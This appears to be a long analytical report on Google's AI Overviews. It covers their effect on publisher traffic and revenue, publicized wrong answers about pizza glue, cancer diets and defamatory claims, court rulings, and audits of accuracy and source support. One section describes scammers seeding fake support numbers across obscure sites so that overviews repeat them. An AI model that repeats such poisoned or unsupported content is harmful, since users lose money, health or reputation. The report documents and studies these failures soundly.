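In a later interview, reported in Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI Overviews*, Google's Reid said that overviews reduced ad clicks on some searches but that growth in searches kept advertising revenue "relatively stable". Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, said in 2025 that "the web is thriving". A few months later, Fortune reported, Google told a court that the open web was in such decline that breaking up its advertising business would hurt publishers further. The two statements are in tension but don't strictly contradict each other, because the court case was about display advertising, which can shrink when advertisers move their money elsewhere even if people visit websites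 as often as before.

### Whether stable clicks and falling publisher traffic can both be true

Google counts clicks to all websites, while Chartbeat and the trade associations count visits only to publishers. If publishers receive a share *p* of all Google's clicks and lose a fraction *f* of them, the total stays the same when clicks to every other site rise by

*f × p ÷ (1 − p)*

| Publishers' share of Google's clicks | Rise elsewhere that offsets a 10% loss | Rise elsewhere that offsets a 33% loss |
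|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4% |
| 20% | 3% | 8% |
| 40% | 7% | 22% |

Google hasn't published this share, but it is probably small. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) examined the browsing of US households on desktop computers and found that Google's referrals were concentrated on a few very large sites, notably Reddit, Amazon and TikTok. A modest increase in clicks to sites like these could offset even a severe drop in clicks to publishers.

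The Digital Content Next survey took place just before Reid's statement, and the 10 percent fall it found could be consistent with a stable total for almost any plausible value of publishers' share of that total. Chartbeat's data, which show a fall of a third, run to the end of 2025, beyond the year Reid described.

The experiments are also consistent with stable total clicks in 2025. In the middle of that year, when overviews were much less common, about 6 percent more searches would have made up for the lost clicks. By mid-2026, it would have taken about 19 percent more. Google's claim may therefore have been true when Reid made it and may be false now.

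Even a stable total number of clicks wouldn't show that overviews are harmless. If searches would have risen by 6 percent without overviews, clicks would have risen by 6 percent too, and websites as a whole lost that growth. To show that overviews don't reduce clicks, Google would need to show that they caused the extra searches, but the experiments found no clear sign of this. Individual publishers can also lose traffic while the total stays stable, if their readers now click on Reddit instead.

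### Other causes of the decline

Google changes its ranking system several times a year, and a site that drops from first place to tenth loses most of its clicks whether or not an AI overview appears. This matters most for individual sites, because across thousands of publishers one site's loss is often another's gain, unless an update moves traffic from publishers in general to forums or shops. The strongest individual cases are therefore sites whose ranking didn't fall. An automotive publisher in the Professional Publishers Association lost 25 percent of the traffic to articles that ranked first, even though its search visibility had risen by 7 percent.

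A publisher's total traffic from Google includes visits from Discover, so it can fall for reasons other than people reading an overview instead of clicking a search result. PPC Land reports, for example, that a ranking update in December 2025 sharply reduced Discover visits to news sites. PPC Land also reports that search fell from 51 to 27 percent of news publishers' referrals in two years. It describes this as a loss of half their search traffic, but the share could fall that much without any loss of search visits if referrals from other sources grew enough.

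Discover can also serve as a comparison group for search, because a quiet year for news should reduce both. The comparison is rough, partly because Google has changed Discover too, including by adding AI summaries. In the year to November 2025, publishers kept 67 percent of their search referrals and 79 percent of their Discover referrals, so search did about 15 percent worse. This is similar to the overall effect the experiments imply for 2026. But if the comparison starts in May 2023, before overviews existed, search did only 4 percent worse than Discover worldwide and no worse in the United States. Chartbeat's totals are therefore consistent with anything from a large effect to almost none, depending on the starting month.

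Chatbots could reduce publishers' traffic by replacing Google searches and by sending fewer visitors than those searches would have. Shi and colleagues studied both effects, using records from October 2024 to July 2025. They found that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74 percent of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it to another site. Websites that rely on advertising also received a much smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's.

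The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because one ChatGPT session can replace several searches, and many sessions, such as those spent drafting a letter, would never have been searches. But the gap was nearly as large when Shi and colleagues compared the same households' use of both services. A website is much less likely to get a visit when a chatbot replaces a search.

It is less clear how many searches chatbots replace. Households that became regular ChatGPT users searched more for the first four weeks. Their searches then declined, and after 20 to 30 weeks were about 39 percent below their earlier level. These households chose when to start, so something else in their lives, such as the end of a job hunt, could explain part of the change.

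To get around this, Shi and colleagues studied what happened after OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search in February 2025 to people without an account. They compared 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that used Google's chatbot, Gemini. Use of ChatGPT rose, but the average number of ordinary searches didn't change, with a margin of error of nearly four a week. Searches fell by 36 percent among households that had searched little before and showed no clear change among the rest. An earlier version of the study, which PPC Land covered in July 2026, used different comparison groups and reported an average fall of 9.4 percent. The November version no longer includes that result.

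These figures give a rough upper estimate of the share of searches Google had lost to ChatGPT by mid-2025. At most 7.9 percent of the households visited ChatGPT in a month, while about 49 percent used Google. If all the ChatGPT households also used Google, they made up 16 percent of its users. If they had searched as much as other users and then cut their searches by 39 percent, Google would have lost about 6 percent of its desktop searches. Chatbots were therefore a real but probably minor cause of publishers' losses at that point. They matter more now. In November 2026, OpenAI said that the number of ChatGPT requests that trigger a web search had reached a fifth of Google's search volume.

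### From visits to money

For a site that lives on display advertising, the loss is simple to estimate:

*lost income = lost page views ÷ 1,000 × income per thousand page views*

Rates vary widely by subject, country and season. For example, a site that earns $9 to $31 per thousand page views and loses 100,000 visits a month would lose $900 to $3,100 a month, or roughly $11,000 to $37,000 a year, if each visitor would have viewed one page. The loss would double if each would have viewed two. Nearly all of this is lost profit, because serving an extra page costs almost nothing. A loss of this size could end a one-person blog but would be negligible for a national newspaper.

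Charleston Crafted lost 70 percent of its traffic and 65 percent of its advertising revenue, which fits this simple model whatever caused the decline. Stereogum, a music blog, lost 70 percent of its ad revenue in 2025. Its founder, Scott Lapatine, mostly blames AI Overviews but also says that Facebook and X hurt the site by showing fewer links. He plans to rely more on paying members.

The estimate leaves out income from subscriptions, which can be worth more than the ads. If one in 10,000 search visitors took out a subscription costing $100 a year, losing 100,000 visits would mean ten fewer subscriptions, or $1,000 less income in the first year. That is more than the lower advertising estimate, and some subscribers stay for many years. The estimate also omits affiliate sales, where a site earns a commission when a reader buys a product it recommends. A review site may lose more from commissions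 than from ads. Licensing fees could offset some of these losses, since an AI company may pay a publisher whether or not anyone clicks.

Publishers with several sources of income can lose search traffic and still grow. People Inc., a large American magazine publisher, lost 70 percent of its Google search referrals in two years, according to AdExchanger, but its digital revenue kept rising slowly. Le Monde gained 24,000 subscribers in July 2026 and another 24,000 in August, both records for the company. Both companies might still have earned more with the visits they lost.

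Early data on French advertising are hard to interpret. Pubstack, which sells advertising software to publishers, found that news sites had 10.8 percent fewer ad auctions in July 2026 than a year earlier, and 15.6 percent fewer in August, the first full month with overviews. The decline also grew on specialist sites but shrank on entertainment sites, from 14.2 to 9.2 percent. Pubstack warns that it can't explain these differences from its data.

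### Advertising on cited pages and on Google's own

Xu and colleagues found display ads on at least 50.6 percent of 61,212 links cited in AI Overviews. The true share may be higher because they counted every link to a social media or video platform as having no ads. The rate varied from about 60 percent for sports to 28 percent for health. Sites without display ads can also lose income when they lose visitors, since many health and legal sites earn money from subscriptions or by finding clients.

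Google's ads stayed on the results page, where users can see them without visiting another site. Xu and colleagues conclude that overviews take income from publishers while preserving Google's. However, only 164 of the 7,583 results pages with an overview (2.2 percent) carried a Google ad. Most of the queries were about sports, entertainment and other trending topics, which attract few advertisers. The study also didn't compare the same searches with and without an overview, so it can't show whether Google lost ads or ad clicks.

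Agarwal and Sen tested this more directly in an experiment and found no change in ad clicks. Seer Interactive reported in September 2025 that the click rate on ads was 6 percent with an overview and 13 percent without one. Selection could explain much of that gap, because people who ask a factual question are less likely to want to buy something. On the best evidence so far, publishers bear most of the advertising loss from overviews and Google bears little or none.

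## Wrong answers that became public, from the 2024 launch to health advice

Most of what the public knows about harm to users comes from incidents in which someone noticed a wrong overview, saved it and told others. These incidents can prove that a certain kind of failure happens, and they often reveal how it happens, but they can't show how often. If 2 billion people each saw ten overviews a month, journalists would have plenty of examples whether the error rate was one in a million, which would produce 20,000 wrong answers a month, or 5 percent, which would produce a billion.

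### Glue on pizza and a daily rock

Google turned overviews on for all US users in May 2024, and people soon shared screenshots of absurd ones. The most famous suggested putting nontoxic glue in pizza to help the cheese stick. Another recommended eating one to three rocks a day. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* mentions others, including a suggestion to put gasoline in spaghetti and a claim that one US president had been Muslim.

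Some of the screenshots were fake. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, wrote in *AI Overviews*, a post from the end of May 2024, that people had invented dangerous answers about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. But Platformer's reporter confirmed that the advice about rocks was a real answer, and Reid admitted that some of the odd answers had appeared.

The glue suggestion came from a joke on a discussion forum. According to MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results*, some of the strange answers came from spoof comments about ten years old. The advice to eat rocks came from an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. A geological software company had republished the article on its website, and the overview linked to that copy. Reid added that practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread.

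### Three ways a summary goes wrong

Working from retrieved web pages doesn't protect an overview from errors like these. Reid's explanation and later cases point to three main causes.

In the simplest case, the summary accurately repeats a bad source. Someone on the forum had recommended glue as a joke. Most readers would have recognized that from the tone and setting, but a language model working from a short extract can repeat it as serious advice.

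A summary can also misrepresent a good source. In January 2026, an overview accused a German publisher of running scams. It cited a law firm's warning that was about a different company and did not mention the publisher.

Finally, some queries have little reliable material to draw on, a gap known as a data void. Nutritionists don't write about how many rocks to eat, so almost nothing besides the satirical article addressed the question. Hundreds of serious pages would have outnumbered a joke article about how long to boil an egg.

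| Cause | Example | Does the cited page support the answer? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad source | Glue on pizza | Yes | Exclude jokes and unreliable sites |
| Misread source | Scam claims about a publisher | No | Check the text against the page |
| Data void | Eating rocks | Yes, but the page is satire | Show no overview |

Checking overviews against their sources would therefore catch only the misreadings. The advice about glue and rocks would have passed.

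### What Google changed in 2024

Google made more than a dozen technical changes soon after the launch. It limited the use of satire, and of user-written content that could produce misleading advice. It kept using forums because Reid considered them a good source of first-hand information. Google also improved its detection of nonsensical queries, restricted overviews on queries where they had been less helpful, and made further refinements for health. Reid wrote that Google looks for changes that help with broad sets of queries rather than just fixing queries one by one.

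Reid also reported that Google had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. This rate covers only answers that Google found to be potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules, so it leaves out ordinary factual errors, such as the wrong year for a battle. On accuracy, she wrote only that overviews had done about as well as featured snippets in Google's own tests, and she gave no figure for either.

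### The Guardian's investigation of health answers

In January 2026, The Guardian published an investigation that found more serious errors in overviews on medical questions. One overview told people with pancreatic cancer not to eat fatty foods. Specialists warned that this reversed the usual advice and could make patients more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). The pancreas helps digest food, so people with the disease often lose weight, and they need enough calories to withstand treatment.

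Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* reports that Anna Jewell, a director at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK, called the answer "completely incorrect". The system may have confused pancreatic cancer with pancreatitis, an inflammation of the same organ for which doctors sometimes recommend a low-fat diet, but this is a guess.

The Guardian described the overview for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" as "masses of numbers, little context", with no allowance for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Even if every number came from a reliable page, the overview could mislead readers, because normal ranges differ between laboratories and patients, and some people with serious liver disease have normal results.

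The danger was that seriously ill people would conclude they were healthy, according to *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws* (Edwards, 2026). An answer like this can mislead without containing a false statement, so even a careful fact-check might miss it. Stuff (2026), a technology website, reports that the Guardian also found wrong information about cancer tests for women.

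On 11 January, Google stopped showing overviews for some of the queries, including the one about liver blood tests, which Edwards describes as disabling specific queries. This removes a dangerous answer quickly but can miss the same question in different words, such as "LFT reference range", which uses the common abbreviation for liver function tests. In its reply to the investigation, Google said, much as it had in 2024, that it works "to make broad improvements", but blocking individual queries is a narrower remedy.

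### Whether anyone came to harm

The specialists warned that these answers could harm patients who believed them, but it is much harder to find out whether any patients were harmed. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, includes this case in its public monitor of AI incidents. But its entry, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence of harm.

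In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, Menczer (2026) argues that the institutions responsible for public health can't see such harm. No record of it exists outside the platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. If a cancer patient cuts out fat after reading an overview and becomes too weak for surgery, the hospital will record the weight loss but probably not the search. The patient may not remember the search, and the overview may have changed by the time anyone looks for it.

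The lack of reported injuries is therefore weak evidence that overviews are safe. But incident reports also leave out the benefits, since a newspaper is unlikely to run a story about an overview that correctly prompted someone to see a doctor. Menczer notes that AI answers can explain medical information in plain language at any hour and help people who face language or literacy barriers.

In November 2026, British health charities, including Macmillan, Cancer Research UK and the British Heart Foundation, wrote an open letter to the UK's Minister for AI. According to Liver UK (2026), which also signed, they want safety standards for AI-generated health information, answers based on trusted British sources, and proper monitoring of how AI answers affect patient safety. Such monitoring would begin to fill the gap Menczer describes.

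### An audit of pregnancy and baby care answers

Audits are better than incidents for estimating how common a problem is, because researchers choose the queries before they see the answers. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care through Google in April 2025. About two thirds came directly from a public record of Bing searches. The rest were reworded versions of such questions, asking, for example, whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants.

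Overviews appeared on 84 percent of the queries. On 322 results pages, Google also showed one of its older featured snippets, and Hu and colleagues compared the two answers by hand.

| How the two answers compared | Share of the 322 pages |
|---|---|
| Consistent | 67.7% |
| Different numbers, such as ages or amounts | 18.7% |
| Other mismatches, such as different conditions or levels of risk | 11.8% |
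| Direct opposites, such as safe and unsafe | 1.8% |

About a third of the pairs were therefore inconsistent. When Hu and colleagues compared only the phrases Google highlighted, which may be all a hurried parent reads, the share rose to 41 percent. Some mismatches could matter a great deal. For example, an answer that pregnant women can eat feta cheese is dangerous if it doesn't say the cheese must be pasteurized.

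But the error rate of overviews could be higher or lower than a third. When an overview and a snippet conflict, the snippet may be wrong. Many of the numerical mismatches concerned questions about timing, where reliable sources may also disagree. At least one answer must be wrong when the two are direct opposites, but that happened on only about six pages. An overview can also be wrong when it agrees with the snippet, because both may contain the same error.

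Only 11 percent of overviews and 7 percent of snippets advised users to consult a health professional. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which answers need a warning, and an answer about how to wrap a baby in a blanket probably doesn't need one. Warnings were more common for the reworded questions, many of which asked directly about safety, but even then only 13 to 21 percent of overviews, depending on the wording, explicitly stressed the need for professional advice. Overall, overviews included warnings slightly more often than the snippets that Google was already showing, so this result doesn't indicate that AI made health searches less safe.

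The audit also provides a rare look at Google's own checks, because Hu and colleagues found 157 overviews that were in the results page's code but hidden from users, about one in nine of those in their data. The hidden ones were much worse. Sixteen percent had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1 percent of those displayed, and only 31 percent were consistent with the snippet, compared with 67 percent. The hidden overviews also often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google's filters evidently stop many bad answers, but the Guardian's examples show that some dangerous ones still got through nine months later.

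### Scam telephone numbers

In 2025, Alex Rivlin, a business owner from Las Vegas, wanted to book a shuttle for a European cruise. According to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*, he searched for "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa" and called the number in Google's AI Overview. A scammer answered. Android Authority reports that Rivlin gave his credit card details and that unauthorized charges followed. He later described the experience to The Washington Post, and Werner (2025) summarizes the Post's account in *Google AI Search Surfaces Scam Number, Dupes Traveler in Cruise Booking Fraud*.

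Scammers probably get their phone numbers into AI Overviews by publishing them next to the names of real companies on many obscure websites. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) attributes this explanation to Wired. Like the glue answer, these errors come from bad sources, but here the sources were planted. Filters for satire don't help, because the pages look like ordinary lists of contact details.

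The trick is easier when there is a data void, such as when a company has no phone number. Another user, in India, looked for the customer service number of Swiggy Instamart, a delivery service, and reached someone who asked them to share their screen and approve a payment request. Instamart offers support only by chat, so every page that lists a phone number for it is wrong.

This kind of fraud is older than AI Overviews. Ovide (2024), in *Don’t trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, found apparent impostors of the airline Delta and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in "People also ask", a separate feature that lists related questions and answers. People who knew Google's systems well got Google to highlight a false number for a business in about 22 minutes. Rivlin's case shows that an overview can lead to a theft, but not that overviews have made such thefts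 more common. They might have, because a number in a summary looks less suspicious than the same number on an unfamiliar website.

False sources can also support more elaborate frauds. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI case against an Oregon man who allegedly posed as a professional football player. He and a partner are accused of taking a total of $1.3 million from dozens of women. Some of the women could have seen the false identity confirmed in an overview when they looked him up, but they might have lost much of the money without any overview.

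### False statements about companies and people

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed late in 2024 that customers were canceling contracts. Some said they had learned from Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. According to the company, no government had ever sued it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company filed a defamation claim against Google in March 2025. If the complaint is accurate, this is an unusually clear example of harm because customers said they had acted on the false answer. Such evidence is rare when patients follow bad health advice.

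LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, described the case of the publisher whose overview cited a warning about another company. The publisher had sued together with one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began with "Yes", said the business was known for dubious practices, and listed signs of the alleged fraud and steps for victims to take. It had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with other companies, and none of the linked pages connected them.

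The wording of the query may have contributed to the error. In their baby care audit, Hu and colleagues compared positive, neutral and negative versions of 118 questions and found no evidence that the overviews followed the tone of the query. But an overview about a small company has much less published material to draw on than one about pregnancy.

The publishers' lawyers complained by email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, new overviews explicitly distinguished the publisher from the dubious company, so the system was able to give the right answer.

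Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and would be liable only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. It pointed to real customer complaints about the publisher on review sites. It also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly.

On 28 May, the court rejected these arguments. It held that an overview is Google's own statement, because it evaluates and combines material in new words. Google could have checked this overview against the pages it cited. The publishers also had nobody else to sue, since the websites had never made the false claims. The court reasoned that a self-contained answer gives users little reason to check the links, and that overviews would be far less useful if everyone had to verify them. Members of the Pew panel hardly ever clicked a link inside an overview, which supports the court's view that users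 have little reason to check.

According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court added that Google had less claim to free speech protection than a human author would, because an AI's opinion is the output of an algorithm and not a person's conviction. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

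The ruling is an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It does not award damages. Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google said in June it would appeal, and that the judgment was not yet final at that point. Google told The Decoder that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate and reflect information on the web. But the court treated this overview differently from a search result because it went beyond what its sources contained.

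A second German court has since applied the same reasoning to AI Mode. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor who was formerly a professor at a university hospital. In August 2026 he learned that when someone searched for his name and the German word for a suspension from work, AI Mode attributed another professor's suspension, criminal conviction and employment disputes to him. He told Google the same day, but it declined to act, and a lawyer's letter in September also failed.

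On 24 September, the regional court in Aachen issued an interim order banning the three versions of the text that the doctor had challenged. The judges thought Google could easily have checked the statements, since its own AI would have identified them as false if Google had given it his objections.

Very few people would search for the doctor's name with the word for a suspension, but those who do are likely to be patients, colleagues or possible employers, and he could lose his reputation or a job over one wrong answer to any of them. Google made a similar point about how rarely people ask how many rocks to eat, but in that case the rarity was reassuring because hardly anyone who asks intends to eat rocks.

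## How often the summaries are right and supported by their sources

An overview can be wrong even when a page it cites supports it, as with the advice to eat rocks, or right when none of its cited pages do. In December 2025, hours before Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua were due to box, an overview named Paul as the winner. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the only cited page supporting this was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. In weather searches, according to Xu and colleagues, an overview may take a correct temperature from Google's own weather data but link to a forecast page that soon shows a different number.

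In early 2026, overviews correctly answered about nine in ten factual questions that had one clear answer. Estimates of the share of statements supported by their sources range from 57 to 89 percent, partly because researchers have counted and checked statements differently.

### The New York Times test

The best-known accuracy figures come from Oumi, an AI startup that tested Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times. The newspaper published the results in April 2026, in an article that the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI created to test language models. Each question has a single answer that doesn't change over time. OpenAI kept only questions that one of its older models had answered incorrectly, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026).

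Oumi ran each question through Google in an automated browser and retried several times if no overview appeared. It collected the overview's text and the passages it linked to. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to compare the overview with the correct answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check each sentence against the passages.

In October 2025, 85 percent of the overviews were correct. In February 2026, after Google had moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3, 91 percent were. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent. Multiplying these figures gives the overall mix:

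| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Overviews became less likely to be wrong, but also less likely to be both right and easy to check.

A single unsupported side remark is enough for an overview to fail the test of full support, so longer overviews fail more often. If every sentence had the same chance of being supported, independently of the others, an 80 percent increase in length by February would explain the whole rise in the share of overviews that failed, from 37 to 56 percent. Oumi says that unsupported statements also became more common, but it gives a rate for individual claims only for Gemini 3, where the sources supported 67 percent of them.

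The standard for correctness is looser because it covers only the answer to the question, not the rest of the overview. Search Engine Land mentions an overview that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date of death. If the question was about his age, that overview counted as correct. The share of overviews with no false statements is therefore probably below 91 percent.

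### Google's objections

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers, that Oumi used one AI to grade another, and that people don't search for questions like these.

Wrong reference answers mostly make the overviews look less accurate than they are. If 3 percent of the reference answers were wrong and the overviews got all of those questions right, the true error rate in February would be 6 percent instead of 9. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3 percentage points of their scores on a smaller, corrected version that Google made, which suggests the problem is modest. Wrong reference answers would also have affected both rounds about equally, so they can't explain the improvement.

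Oumi points out that AI grading is standard in the industry, including at Google, and that people checked a sample of the judgments. They found that HallOumi made hardly any mistakes on 25 accurate overviews. This is somewhat reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out a noticeably higher error rate.

Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point about the questions was "somewhat valid". The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that a test built from questions a model has already answered wrongly will produce more errors than everyday searches.

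But everyday searches are not always easier than SimpleQA, which leaves out breaking news, practical advice and disputed questions. Disputed questions may have no single right answer, yet when Grossman and colleagues searched for debate topics, such as whether to restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming, a third of the overviews opened with a yes or a no. OpenAI has also published the SimpleQA questions with their answers, so newer models may have seen some in training, which would make overviews look more accurate than they are.

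Google could resolve much of the uncertainty about how often its overviews are right by publishing their accuracy rate for real searches. In a test it published of Gemini 3 working without search, 28 percent of the answers were wrong. Google says overviews do better because they retrieve web pages first. If that test is comparable with Oumi's, retrieval removes about two thirds of the errors. Both results are dated because Google launched Gemini 3.5 in May 2026.

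### Claims in trending searches

Xu and colleagues checked whether the cited pages supported the overviews, but not whether the overviews were correct. Their trending searches from March and April 2026 produced 7,583 overviews. They downloaded the cited pages and used xAI's language model Grok 4.1 Fast to split each overview into individual claims and compare each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited. This gave them 98,020 checkable claims from 7,491 overviews.

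| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 (one page says 2023) |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) |
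| Not in any cited page | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on the website AXS |

The last three rows make up the 11 percent of claims without support, including 4.1 percent that a cited page contradicted or that the pages disagreed on.

Two people independently checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and their final labels matched the model's on 98. In the other two, the model had rated the support too highly. The checkers agreed with all 60 verdicts of "unsupported", so the model probably flagged few claims wrongly. The check gives less assurance about the claims that the model marked as clearly supported, because they make up 85 percent of the data but only 20 were checked, and one of those was wrong. If one in 20 of all such claims had no support, the unsupported share would be about 15 percent, but the mislabeled claim may only have deserved the "vaguer" label.

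Other problems with the study make overviews look worse. The researchers could not read pages on social media and video sites, and 5,658 of the claims they marked as contradicted or missing came from overviews that cited such pages. If those pages supported all of these claims, the share of unsupported claims would fall to 5.3 percent. Weather pages also changed before the researchers downloaded them, which helps explain why only 48 percent of claims in the climate category had support. Health claims had the most support, at 95 percent, but the sample included only 74 overviews on health.

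Fifty-eight percent of the overviews had at least one unsupported claim, close to the 56 percent that Oumi found among correct answers in February. Only 11 percent of individual claims were unsupported, but the overviews in this study averaged 13 claims each, so a small failure rate per claim can affect most overviews.

### Health questions in September 2026

A later test found that the cited sources gave the summaries much weaker support. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, ran 3,611 health questions through Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, each with grading criteria written by physicians. Half were longer than 31 words, so they resemble questions to a chatbot more than ordinary searches. Google showed an Overview for 96 percent of the 3,611 questions.

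Agnoli and colleagues used a public version of the HallOumi model to compare statements with the pages cited for them. The model classified 47 percent of the statements it could check as supported. In a sample of 100 statements, it classified 54 as supported, while human checkers found support for 67. After correcting for this difference, the researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 57 percent of the statements, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 45 to 69 percent.

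About a fifth of the content in the overviews was factual claims without a citation, and 9 percent of overviews cited nothing at all. Among overviews on high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, 18 percent had no sources, compared with 6 percent on low-risk questions. This pattern was weaker among short questions, where 6 percent of all overviews had no sources. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found at least one source in every overview on trending topics. Aral and colleagues found sources on 92 percent of AI answers in 2024 and 2025, but on only half of those about Covid.

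Agnoli and colleagues also used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to grade the overviews by the physicians' criteria. The overviews earned 54 percent of the available points for accuracy and 22 percent for completeness. These scores are less bad than they look, because most of the lost accuracy points were for omissions rather than false statements, and because the physicians wrote the criteria for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer.

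The false statements are more worrying. For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22 percent of the overviews for those questions made at least one of them. One claim to avoid was that checking blood levels every two weeks is enough for a drug that can become toxic within days. The physicians chose mistakes they could foresee, so 22 percent isn't the error rate for health searches in general. On questions about possible emergencies, 95 percent of overviews advised seeking care with the right urgency.

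An overview's accuracy and completeness had almost no correlation with how well its sources supported it (0.01). Overviews with no sources scored as well as the rest on accuracy and completeness. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely on what it learned in training, that it may write the answer first and then look for matching links, or that the pages may be out of date, but they can't tell which is right. Noise could also be part of the explanation, because imperfect models produced both scores and errors in either would hide a weak relationship. Among short questions, the correlation was slightly positive (0.06). Even so, a supporting link seems to be very little evidence that a health answer is accurate and complete.

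### Why the support rates differ

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | Hard trivia | Trending searches | Long health questions |
| Compared with | Cited passages | Full text of all cited pages | Pages cited for the statement |
| Unit | Sentence | Single fact | Statement |
| Model used as judge | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi |
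| Supported | 67% | 89% | 57% |

Splitting sentences into single facts probably explains much of the gap between 67 and 89 percent. In an example from Xu and colleagues, two sentences about the American football draft became five claims. Suppose that a typical sentence contains two and a half facts and that each has an 89 percent chance of being supported, independently of the others. The chance that the whole sentence is supported is then

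*0.89<sup>2.5</sup> = 0.75*

That alone would close more than half of the gap. The true effect is probably smaller, because unsupported facts tend to cluster in the same overviews.

Oumi also compared each overview only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so its figure is closer to what someone would see after clicking a link and glancing at the highlighted text. It counted a claim as unsupported if the relevant fact was two paragraphs further down the page. Xu and colleagues accepted support from anywhere on any cited page, which makes their figure closer to what a patient reader could confirm.

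How often the cited sources support an answer also depends on the question. Hundreds of news sites report who won an Oscar, so almost any page that Google cites will confirm it, whereas the answer to a SimpleQA question may appear on only a few obscure pages. In the health test's uncorrected figures, support fell from 52 percent on the simplest questions to 46 percent on the most complex. This difference is fairly small, so complexity can't explain most of the gap between studies.

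Finally, the judges differ in strictness. The public version of HallOumi rejected many statements that people accepted, while the few mistakes that people found in Grok's verdicts were too lenient. But Oumi used a newer version of HallOumi, and its own small check didn't find the same strictness. To measure how much each difference matters, researchers would have to apply both methods to the same overviews.

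### Whether overviews cite better sources than ordinary results

Aral and colleagues found that overviews cite low-credibility websites more often than ordinary results do. Xu and colleagues found that sites cited in overviews were more credible on average than the other links on the page.

The two teams measured credibility differently. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, and merged its "medium" and "low" ratings into one category. Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings. Reuters scores 1 and Facebook about 0.4. Sources in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all links on the first page of results.

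A finer scale can separate sites that a broad category groups together, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. When Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison using Media Bias/Fact Check, overviews still scored higher. Another measure, based on how news sites link to one another, showed no clear difference.

The choice of queries and links probably matters more. The first pages of results that Xu and colleagues collected had about 32 links each, far more than the traditional ten. Half of those links led to social media, videos and other user-generated content, compared with 14 percent of the links in overviews. Trending searches about sports and entertainment bring up many such posts. Aral and colleagues mostly used questions from older research collections, such as "Google Natural Questions", which probably bring up fewer of them.

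Xu and colleagues also compared overviews with only the top of the page, and the result depended on how far down they went:

| Ordinary links included | Credibility of ordinary links | Credibility of overview sources |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.78 | 0.74 |
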